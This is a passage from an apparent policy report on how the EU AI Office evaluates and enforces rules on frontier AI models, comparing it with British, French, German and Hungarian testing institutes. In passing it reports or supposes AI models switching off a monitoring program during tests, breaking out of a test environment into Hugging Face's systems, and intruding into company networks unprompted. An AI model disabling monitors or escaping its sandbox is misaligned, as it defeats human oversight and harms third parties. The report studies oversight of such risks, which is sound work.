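The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Under the implementing regulation, it can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep the successful applicants on a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or buy the work under the EU's general budget rules.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments as an evaluator and any contracts with the provider in question or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable information security. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end an appointment if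 serious doubts arise about the expert's independence.

Many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models probably gained it by working with the companies that make them. If the Commission excluded all of them, it would have few experts to choose from. The regulation therefore makes recent contracts a factor in the decision rather than an automatic bar.

### Corrective measures and fines

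A safety institute that finds a dangerous capability can warn the developer and its own government. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level, so testing is part of the legal case for such a request.

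Although the measure is called a "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Many cases may end earlier, because the Commission can close the matter if the provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce the risk and the Commission makes that commitment binding.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This may be the regulation's most contestable provision, because the articles that authorise the regulation cover detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards in fining cases but do not mention interim measures. A company that received such an order could argue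 in court that the Commission had given itself a new power.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. It can fine a provider for refusing access even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

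Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. It must also give the provider access to the file, though other parties' secrets remain protected. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, from the day it ends.

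The Digital Omnibus of 2026 gave the office some stronger powers over AI systems than it has over models. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office can inspect the EU premises of a company whose AI system it supervises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties for non-compliance of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For model providers, Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Commission only the power to fine, although it mentions periodic payments when explaining how to set an amount.

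The difference matters less than it seems, because the leading developers also sell chatbots built on their own models, and the office supervises those chatbots as AI systems. The office may use what it finds in an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, which on a plain reading include the rules on models. A more practical limit is that inspections cannot reach any researchers and computers a company may keep outside the Union.

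### An imagined model

Suppose an American company plans to train a model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold, and sell it in Europe. Its computers perform 5 × 10²³ operations a day, so training will last 60 days and cross 10²⁵ FLOP on day 20. The company knows on day 1 that the model will reach the threshold, so it has to notify the Commission by day 14, before the model reaches it.

The company argues in its notification that the model is mainly for writing software and poses no systemic risk. The Commission rejects this argument on the grounds that skill at writing software could also help an attacker, and adds the model to the published list.

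The company has signed the Code, so it evaluates the model and hires an outside firm to do the same. In one test, on the mock office network described earlier, the model fetches the hidden file in 2 of 40 attempts (5%). The company judges the risk acceptable and releases the model.

Two months later, security researchers report that criminals are using the model in real attacks. The Scientific Panel examines the evidence, and 34 of its 60 members vote for a qualified alert. The AI Office informs the Board and sends the company a request for information. The company replies fully and on time, disclosing that both it and the outside firm had stopped each attempt after one hour.

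Since the company has answered properly, the office might struggle to claim that the information was insufficient. It relies on the risk ground instead, consults the Board and opens its own evaluation. The Commission's decision gives the company ten days to provide access to the model with and without its safeguards and to switch off logging. Two panel members run the test for the Commission, allowing ten hours per attempt. The model now succeeds in 18 of 40 attempts (45%), and the safeguards stop few of them.

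The Act does not set a success rate at which a model becomes too dangerous, so the Commission has to decide whether 45% on a mock network, together with the reports of real attacks, amounts to a serious and substantiated concern. It would also need to consider whether other models on the market do just as well, because restricting one would achieve little if they do.

The Commission concludes that the concern is serious and opens a structured dialogue. The company could offer to limit the most capable version to customers whose identity it has checked, and the Commission could make that promise binding, but the company disputes the test and offers nothing. The Commission requests better safeguards and, when the company does not provide them, tells it to restrict the model's availability in the EU.

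If the company ignores that too, the Commission sends preliminary findings, waits at least 21 days for a reply and can then impose a fine. The company can appeal to the Court. The Act sets no overall timetable for these steps, and a fast-moving developer might replace the model before the case ends. The Commission could shorten the process with an interim measure, but only if it found signs of an infringement as well as an urgent risk.

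If the company had agreed, a voluntary institute could have run the same test, perhaps before release. It could have told the company about the ten-hour result and advised its own government, but it could not have obtained the model from an unwilling company or restricted its sale.

### Powers and working capacity

An office could hold all the powers in the AI Act, including a right of access, and still lack what it needs to run a good test. In the imagined case, somebody had to build the mock network, notice that one hour was too short and decide what a fair comparison would be. A working laboratory has people who have made such decisions many times, as well as secure computers, tests that developers have not seen, and records of how earlier models performed.

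The Omnibus added a rule that the AI Office must receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act, which suggests that lawmakers did not consider its resources secure. The preamble calls for a sufficient number of permanent staff with technical expertise. But the rule names no sum and is subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so it does not guarantee the office any particular amount of money.

Defenders of the office answer that the law does not require it to do all the testing itself. Outside experts who evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf can use access that the Commission has compelled, which they would have no right to when working alone. The Act already uses this arrangement elsewhere. When high-risk AI systems under the office's supervision need an independent assessment before sale, the Commission must entrust the work to specialist bodies, and the company pays for it.

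The office also does not need to own enough computing power to run every leading model, because it can require the provider to make the model available on the provider's own computers, at a speed suited to the test. It has some technical experience from helping to run the cybersecurity tests in the network's third joint exercise.

The AI Office can also encourage careful testing without running many tests itself. A company has a reason to test carefully if it knows the Commission can demand its records and repeat its evaluation, just as the possibility of a tax audit influences many people who are never audited. This works only if companies believe the office could find a mistake, so the office needs enough skill to find one.

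The AI Office needs expertise of its own even if it hires outside experts, because someone there has to choose the evaluators, set the question and recognise a poor answer, particularly if a company's lawyers are going to attack the results. Secrecy is a harder problem. Governments may be unwilling to share the classified knowledge behind some weapons-related tests with the Commission or its contractors, and Article 92 gives the Commission no right to it.

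The powers also suit investigations better than continuous research. The office has to choose a legal ground, consult the Board and give reasons before it can compel access. These requirements are reasonable when a company may face a fine, but a safety institute often wants to try a new method on several models without suspecting any wrongdoing. The office can ask developers to volunteer for such work, as the British and American institutes do, but a developer might hesitate to show its weaknesses to the body that can punish it for them.

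## The case for separating evaluation from enforcement

That hesitation is one reason to have separate bodies test models and enforce the rules. Critics also say that regulators hire too slowly and pay too little to attract the few people who can test advanced models. Research on evaluation may also suffer if the researchers have to work on enforcement cases.

Jimmy Farrell (2026) presses the complaint about hiring in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) come closest to making the arguments about disclosure and research in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. All of them expect the AI Office to test models, so none goes as far as the full case for separation.

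### What a developer risks by sharing

Suppose a company discovers, two weeks before a release, that its new model switched off a monitoring program in 3 of 200 test runs. If the company shows the test logs to the British institute, it may get advice and perhaps some pressure to delay. If it shows them to the AI Office, the logs could also become evidence that the company assessed the risk badly. Its lawyers would probably advise it to give the office only what the law requires.

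Thurnherr and colleagues do not make this claim about fines. They list the office's role as a regulator among the differences that any cooperation with the British institute must account for. They would also have the two bodies work separately on evaluations that need sensitive information or deep access to a model, because sharing secrets more widely than necessary makes leaks more likely.

By one count, the British institute had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, while the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations. Developers may prefer an evaluator without enforcement powers, but a shortage of staff explains the gap at least as well, because the office could not yet fine anyone and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser.

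Some later evidence suggests that companies avoid dealing with the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the office's first requests for information, in August 2026, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks on compliance. However, the requests concerned copyright and transparency rather than dangerous capabilities. The head of the AI safety unit, Matthieu Delescluse, said that it was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting. Companies can attend such talks without disclosing much.

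The argument also applies only to material that a provider is free to withhold. A provider has to hand over the documents that the AI Act requires, whether or not it trusts the office. If it doesn't, it could still withhold early drafts, unexplained results and failed experiments, which are often what a researcher most wants to see.

### Confidentiality and evidence

Article 78 of the AI Act deals with confidentiality. Its aim, according to the preamble passage reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 167*, is for everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as the Act's effective implementation and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. The rules limit who may see a company's secrets, but they do not guarantee that the Commission will not act on them.

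The rules on evaluations and fines, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, do not prevent it from using what a company shows the office during an evaluation as evidence against that company. The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. The provisions on access to the case file expressly leave it free to disclose and use information that it needs to prove an infringement. A request for access to a model also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, normally up to a limit of ten years.

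A company that voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings still risks their disclosure, because the rules treat it as having agreed that the Commission may show them to the accused provider under the file-access procedure. If that provider is a competitor, its outside lawyers and technical experts may read the documents without redactions, but its own employees may not. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

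Companies also face a risk when they answer informal questions about AI systems rather than models. According to Mondaq, a company need not reply to a simple request about a system that the office supervises, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. A company worried about fines may therefore decide that not replying is safer than replying quickly.

The implementing regulation has no provision for sharing such material with foreign safety institutes, and it does not settle whether the office may do so. Once proceedings are open, the Commission may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information unless the AI Act or the rules on file access allow it. But if the Commission finds an overriding interest in disclosing material that a company calls confidential, it may disclose it after giving the company a week to object. It may override an objection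 with a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least a week ahead. Sharing a test method that contains no company secrets would be much easier than sharing the logs of a particular model.

An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the opposite criticism of the confidentiality rules, arguing that Article 78 protects secrecy at the expense of oversight. It proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. This would reduce the danger of leaks, but developers would still have to worry about fines.

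A separate testing body would not fully solve that problem either. If a company showed its logs to an independent institute, the Commission could still demand the same logs from the company whenever it needed them to assess compliance. To keep companies candid, lawmakers would have to limit the use of voluntary test results as evidence. They could write such a limit for the existing AI Office, but they would then have to decide what happens when a voluntary result reveals an urgent danger.

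### How many people work on the most capable models

Reports on the office's staff in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave figures that look inconsistent because they count different groups. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gave the most detailed figures, which came from a Commission official. Other figures come from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), tportal, and the New York Times, whose estimate *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) repeated.

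| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| Late July | 37 | Officials in unit A3, which oversees the most advanced models | tportal |
| 30 July | 38 | The AI safety team | Soares |
| 30 July | 34 | The regulation and compliance team | Soares |
| 30 July | About 35 | People working on enforcement, as estimated by the campaign group SaferAI | Soares |
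| 30 July | 145 | The whole AI Office | Soares |
| 27 September | About 40 | The AI safety unit | Uuk, from the New York Times |

The figures of 36, 37, 38 and about 40 almost certainly describe the same unit. The difference between July and September may be due to rounding rather than recruitment. The safety and compliance teams, which share responsibility for models, together had 72 people in July, about half of the office. They include lawyers, policy officials and technical staff.

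The Commission also proposed 38 additional enforcement posts, which happens to be the size of the safety team. Soares reported that these posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. A day later, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the expansion as already under way, although it was still a proposal that needed funding.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to expand the team from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, similarly suggests that the work will probably need more than 150 people. Neither article explains the basis for its figure, so the figures are better evidence of dissatisfaction with the team's current size than of the right size.

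### Pay, contracts and vacancies

Headcount matters less if the office can hire the right people. Dagens PS blames the slow recruitment largely on rigid EU pay scales, which compete badly with AI companies' salaries. Farrell adds that the office's technology specialists are contract agents in grade FG IV. They must renew their contracts every year and can stay for at most six years. A specialist who joined in 2024 would have to leave by 2030, just as the think tanks hope the team will reach full strength.

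The British government made exceptions to its normal rules. According to Farrell, it offered technical experts double the regular civil service salary and counted the cost as research and development, under capital spending. It also introduced "class approvals" to speed up recruitment for the institute.

The AI Office has had particular trouble filling senior posts. It opened applications for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024, and the job was still vacant in April 2026. Farrell thinks the role's extremely high stakes are the likely reason, though the conditions he criticises may also have put candidates off. The AI safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who led the whole office, ran it herself. tportal reports that Delescluse, whom the Commission appointed in January 2026, was a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience.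 He had worked on telecoms policy, roaming prices and technology funding, but had no direct experience of AI safety.

These gaps lasted while the unit was preparing the Code of Practice and the start of enforcement. They support the claim that the Commission has struggled to build a testing body, but they do not show that regulation caused the trouble. The British institute is part of a government department, and it recruited well because ministers changed its pay and hiring rules. If the EU moved its testers to a separate body but kept the same contracts, it would have the same difficulty.

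### The British budget

Britain has also committed more money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's 2025 spending plans gave the AI Security Institute £240 million. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum in the Budget on 28 October. SCL, a British association for technology law, lists the £120 million as part of an AI package worth more than £600 million.

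If the new money comes on top of the earlier award, the total is £360 million. That covers all of the institute's work, including research, and is not an annual budget. The closest EU figure is a €9 million tender for outside firms to evaluate models, which Farrell mentions. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the tender covers one set of contracts and the office's staff are paid from other funds. The tender does let the office buy expertise that its pay scales would not attract.

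The British figures also don't include a number of testers to compare with the 36 or 40 people in Brussels. Britain clearly spends heavily on its institute and pays its experts well by public standards, but the budget alone doesn't show how many more people it has for the same work.

### Research and case work

Researchers who develop evaluations often abandon a test halfway, change its time limit or discover that last year's result was wrong. A regulator needs a method it can defend against a company's lawyers and perhaps in court, so it has an incentive to settle on a protocol and keep it. If the office published a better test during a case, the company could cite it as evidence that the original was unreliable.

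Case work also affects which questions people study. Chloé Touzet, the policy lead at SaferAI, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited resources on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested that it might start with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible incident. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights campaign group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, or let headlines drive its work.

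Both are advising on priorities for an office that has too few people to cover everything. A research institute can spend a year on a danger that has not yet produced a complaint. A regulator finds that harder after a public failure. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, later said that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such rapid change, according to Uuk. He was complaining that enforcement was too weak, and strengthening it could leave even less time for research.

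Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the British institute and the AI Office divide the work by strengths. The British institute might lead on new evaluation methods, the capabilities of the most advanced models and open-source testing tools. The AI Office could study how to standardise evaluations and build them into regulation, and support outside firms that develop tests. They point to the British institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as something both the office and companies subject to the AI Act could use.

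This arrangement would free much of the research from case work, but the EU would depend on another government's choice of research subjects. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that specialisation puts one side at a disadvantage when the other's tools or results are useful only in its own country or reflect its own political priorities.

Keeping researchers close to investigators also has advantages. Researchers who see real incidents learn which laboratory tests missed something, and a regulator can demand records that an outside researcher may never obtain. The AI Office could reserve some of its safety team's time for research, though that would be hard with about 40 people and a growing caseload.

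### What enforcement adds

Farrell objects to copying the British institute mainly because it relies entirely on developers' goodwill. He praises its speed. It published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, within six days of the company's announcement. But Britain had no comparable legal power to act on the results.

The AI Office can run its own evaluation if a company answers poorly, which gives the company a reason to answer properly the first time. According to tportal, Delescluse said in London in early 2026 that the Commission had ways to make companies use state-of-the-art methods for evaluating their models and the risks. The Commission also has a confidential tool for whistleblowers and, according to AP, reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. These let it learn things that management would rather not share,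 which partly answers the argument about disclosure.

The Code of Practice shows what voluntary cooperation can and cannot achieve when it is backed by law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta did not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares. Meta can refuse the Code but still has to comply with the Act, whereas a company that refuses a British request has no further obligation.

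The office's leverage is weakest before a model's release, when the voluntary institutes do some of their most useful work. According to Uuk, The New York Times found that it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the Hugging Face breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Farrell argues that the Act applies as early as the first stage of training if the company plans to sell the model in the EU, citing a passage in the preamble about risks "along the entire lifecycle of the model". Until a court or a contested case settles the point, a developer can dispute an early demand from the office and still invite the British institute to test the same model.

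Political pressure can also weaken the threat of fines. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. If the Commission becomes reluctant to impose fines, companies may bear the costs of dealing with a regulator while the public gets little of the benefit. A separate evaluator could at least publish its findings without having to decide on penalties, although a finding against an American company might still cause a dispute.

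### Combining the two strengths

Farrell would keep testing and enforcement together. He recommends more resources and permanent contracts for the AI Office, along with administrative changes like those that let the British institute pay more and hire faster. He also wants the office's experts to be able, when a model's capabilities jump, to directly contact the staff of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, and of Ursula von der Leyen. He thinks the Commission president and national leaders should have their own advisers on advanced AI, as the British prime minister does.

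These proposals address the shortage of skills but do little to ease companies' fear of disclosure, and one of them could increase it. Farrell suggests that a future revision of the AI Act could require developers to obtain authorisation before placing a model with systemic risk on the market. The office would then see every such model before release, whatever the company preferred, but the test results would determine whether the company could sell its product. Developers would have a strong incentive to prepare for the test and to dispute its results.

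Thurnherr and colleagues start from two existing institutions and ask how closely they should work on each task. They distinguish four levels:

- Collaboration means that both teams work on the same problem, for example by jointly testing models that are already on the market.
- Coordination means that each body adapts its work to the other's, for example by agreeing who evaluates which systems.
- Communication means that they inform each other without expecting a change of course, for example about incidents.
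- Separation means that they work independently, for example on tests that require sensitive information.

One proposal is to start with a memorandum of understanding on evaluations and to jointly fund researchers who would spend time in both offices. The two bodies could also recognise each other's results, so that a company would not have to repeat every test. Each could still set its own risk thresholds, because how much danger to accept is a political decision. For instance, both might agree that a model completes a simulated attack in 45% of attempts, while only the EU decides that this justifies restrictions.

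But the most valuable findings often come from the sensitive tests that the plan would keep separate. The AI Office could learn how the British institute builds a biological test without learning how a particular unreleased model performed. If the institute shared such a result, the office might use it in an enforcement case, and developers might then become as cautious with the institute as they are with the office. The two bodies would need to tell companies in advance which results they share and for what purpose. Sharing methods instead of results avoids most of that problem, but the AI Office still needs enough skilled people to apply those methods to the models it supervises.

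## The case for national institutes or a new European body

The AI Office could also find skilled testers and methods inside the Union. France and Germany have set up national institutes because they believe a government needs experts who answer to it and can see its classified information. Both say their institutes complement the AI Act's enforcement rather than replace it. Hungary prefers a new EU-level team that would work inside the developers' laboratories.

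### France's INESIA

The French government inaugurated its Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before the Paris summit. The official announcement, which Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l'Institut national pour l'évaluation* reproduces, says that the institute unites existing bodies without creating a new legal structure. INESIA therefore presumably relies on its members to hire staff and sign contracts. There are four of them:

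- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the computer science research institute
- LNE, the national metrology laboratory
- PEReN, a government team that gives technical help to regulators of digital services

Two offices steer INESIA: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which acts for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. They tasked it with analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the regulation of AI, and evaluating the performance and reliability of models. Its members already had relevant experience. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software, image processing and robots, though most such systems are very different from today's leading models.

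INESIA published its first roadmap about a year after it was founded. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, several of which serve the AI Act directly. INESIA is to supply evaluation tools to the 16 or more national authorities that enforce the Act in France. It will also build an open-source library for testing detectors of machine-generated text, images and sound. Another project, led by ANSSI, catalogues known attacks on AI products and develops penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) for outside auditors to run.

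The projects on systemic risk are closer to the work of the British institute. According to LeMagIT, independent researchers and companies already check some risks, such as the manipulation of information, but outsiders usually have to accept the developers' own assessments for offensive hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To counterbalance this reliance on developers, INESIA's members plan to identify the most useful research, assess ways of reducing the risks and build sets of test data, then do the same for AI agents. This work is at an early stage, and the roadmap doesn't show whether the members can carry it out.

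### The German institute

Germany's National Security Council, chaired by the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI security institute. The government wanted to pool its capacity to analyse advanced models, work more closely with similar institutes abroad and promote common standards. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that world-class experts should quickly test new models such as Claude Mythos and advise the government on them (dpa-AFX, *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*). Mythos had already caused alarm in Germany, where people were debating whether attackers could use it against the financial system (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

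The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reports that Bitkom, the industry association, wants Germany to follow Britain's AI Security Institute "as closely as possible". Bitkom asks for salaries outside the public pay scales, secure computers, flexible structures and political support at the highest level. It argues that without these, the German institute could not test models on equal terms with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

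Germany began with a more modest design. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" institution whose core comes from two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles security, meaning protection against attacks and misuse. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy among other things, handles safety, meaning the prevention of unintended failures. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives the example of a medical AI that misses a tumour, and notes that the boundary between safety and security is not always clear. When a model under test breaks into a real company's computers without being asked to, both agencies have a reason to investigate.

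The nucleus also fits poorly with the main argument for a separate institute. Interest groups want the German institute to be clearly distinct from regulators, including these two agencies, so that developers will trust it. The BSI has said that the institute will not regulate companies or supervise the market. But a developer that shares a damaging result would still be giving it to people from a regulator, much as it would in Brussels. A permanent institute with its own staff could be more convincingly separate.

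A ministry spokesperson said that by early August the nucleus was working and had begun exchanges with the AI Office and with French and British counterparts. The formal announcement followed on 31 August, without a ceremony. In an analysis updated after the launch, Pralle and colleagues still listed the institute's exact scope, financial freedom and permanent location as open questions. The institute had started in Berlin, but Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were also competing to host it.

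Scope matters most, because it determines whom the institute must hire. The National Security Council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. The August announcement extended the scope to AI's opportunities and to sharing security findings with businesses and civil society. Outside proposals include weapons risks and loss of control. The digital ministry has promised to expand the institute's subjects and capacity in a second phase. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, partly for flexibility.

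### The other member states

Member states other than France and Germany may also have teams testing advanced models inside a cybersecurity agency or a university. Germany's BSI did some of this work before the institute existed.

Member states have been slow to complete even the simpler task of naming the authorities that enforce the AI Act. In November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, 16 of them had still not properly done so, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026), an Armenian news report. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only a provisional choice. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late states.

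These authorities supervise products and are not safety institutes, so a state that is late to appoint an authority could still set up an institute quickly. But a government that cannot appoint an existing agency to a legally required role will probably struggle to build a laboratory that no law requires. If evaluation depended on national institutes alone, a few large states would have them and the rest would rely on what those states chose to share.

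### National security

The legal argument for national institutes starts from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2 of the AI Act likewise does not affect the states' powers over national security.

Tests for cyber and weapons risks involve these powers because testers need sensitive information. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, they need a reliable account of what useful help would be, parts of which may be classified. Even a list of the model's mistakes could be dangerous, since a reader could use it to see which steps to correct. A realistic hacking test might copy a power company's network or use a software flaw that an intelligence service has discovered and kept secret. The results may show how an attacker could harm a particular country, and what that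 country's own services could do with the same model. Few governments would want to circulate such material among all 27 member states.

French and German practice reflects this view. INESIA answers partly to the secretariat that prepares France's defence councils, and a security council created the German institute. In October 2026 President Macron devoted a defence council to AI. According to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, the Élysée called AI a strategic field that raised major questions of national security and sovereignty, comparable to space and nuclear technology.

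However, Article 4(2) does not give the states a monopoly on testing for dangerous capabilities. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of telephone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because it serves national security. The AI Act also regulates a commercial product, and harm to public security is one of the risks it covers. The Commission can therefore test whether a model on the European market is good at hacking, but it has no right to a government's classified answer key. The treaty supports leaving some tests to national governments, but it is a much weaker reason for excluding the AI Office from all testing for dangerous capabilities.

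### Hungary's safety team

In October 2026 Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) in an informal discussion paper. The team's EU experts would work with developers while they were still building and testing a model. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), a Hungarian report of an interview with Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, the team could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development of a model it judged dangerous.

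Tanács defended the plan on 1 December, when EU ministers met in Brussels. He noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently proposed something similar, including a role for independent experts in development and testing. But Tanács said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take over these initiatives. He also argued that European countries would achieve far more together than separately. The plan would make the evaluators' presence in the laboratories mandatory, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting.

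The plan is attractive because of its timing. A developer can dispute the AI Office's right to test a model before release, but an embedded team would already be inside the company, where it could see failed experiments and early warnings that never reach a formal report. The team could also object before the company had spent months preparing a launch.

The obstacle is that most of the laboratories are in the United States. Hungary could not station EU officials in California without the company's consent, and the American government would probably object, since President Trump opposes global regulation of AI. The EU might make the team's presence a condition of selling a model in Europe, but that would need new legislation, and a company could respond by releasing its best models elsewhere first. The power to stop development would also go beyond the AI Act, which lets the Commission restrict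 a model or withdraw it from the European market but not halt a training run in another country.

Hungary also wants evaluators to be vetted in advance and hold security clearances, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which cites Politico's account of the paper. National authorities do that vetting, so even an EU team would depend on the member states' security services. The paper also proposes a network of national contact points for cases in which a provider loses control of a model. The network would be easier to set up than FAST because it would not need anyone inside a laboratory.

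Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, accepts that access is necessary but argues that it does not settle what counts as safe. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task but had declined. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 20 and fails at 50. It scores 50% under OpenAI's rule and 30% if only completed tasks count. An evaluator inside the laboratory, whether from the AI Office or a national institute, would see both numbers but would still need some basis for choosing between them. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments, and that developers disclose their choices at each one.

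Several ministers at the December meeting called for international cooperation on AI safety. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, said Europe must play an important part in creating a framework. Supporting a framework falls well short of supporting FAST, and France has its own institute to protect.

### Other proposals for European capacity

Finland and Estonia made a less specific request in a letter before EU leaders met to discuss AI in November 2026. They asked for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models and their safety and security risks, and for EU measures to respond to serious incidents. A stronger AI Office, a new agency or a group of national institutes could each meet that request.

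A group of experts wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) in a personal capacity between May and September, without funding or editorial direction from companies, governments or EU institutions. Its contributors include Margrethe Vestager, a former executive vice-president of the Commission, and Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics. Contributors do not necessarily support every recommendation. The strategy treats guaranteed access to the most capable AI as crucial for Europe and focuses on securing access to foreign models, because a successful European one would be extremely expensive.

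The recommendation most relevant to evaluation in Tech.eu's summary of the strategy, *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026), is to bring frontier AI expertise into the EU institutions. This suggests building capacity at EU level rather than national level, though not necessarily in a new body, since the AI Office is the obvious place for such experts. The strategy also recommends that governments include AI threats in their crisis plans. One of its authors presented it to the member states' representatives on the AI Board on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

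Two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, went further on independence. Their joint statement of 16 November, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, urged Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. The groups recommended more expertise and evaluation infrastructure, and stronger tests for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also wanted evaluators to learn from near misses as well as failures.

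In their summary, the advisers assign this work to "Europe" without saying whether EU institutions or national governments should do it. They also call for full enforcement of the AI Act, which is a reason to keep a strong AI Office whatever else the EU builds. Leaving research on new evaluation methods to the British institute would fit poorly with their wish to reduce strategic dependencies.

The Commission has already promised a European evaluation capacity by 2027 in its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, according to DCOD's *Plan d'action cybersécurité et IA* (2026). Testers would examine advanced models for cyber risks before they reach the market, including their resistance to poisoned training data and to hidden instructions in the text they read. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, would build a secure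 platform with replicas of real infrastructure. Using existing institutions avoids the long argument over creating a new one, but the plan covers only cybersecurity, not the full range of systemic risks.

### Duplicated tests

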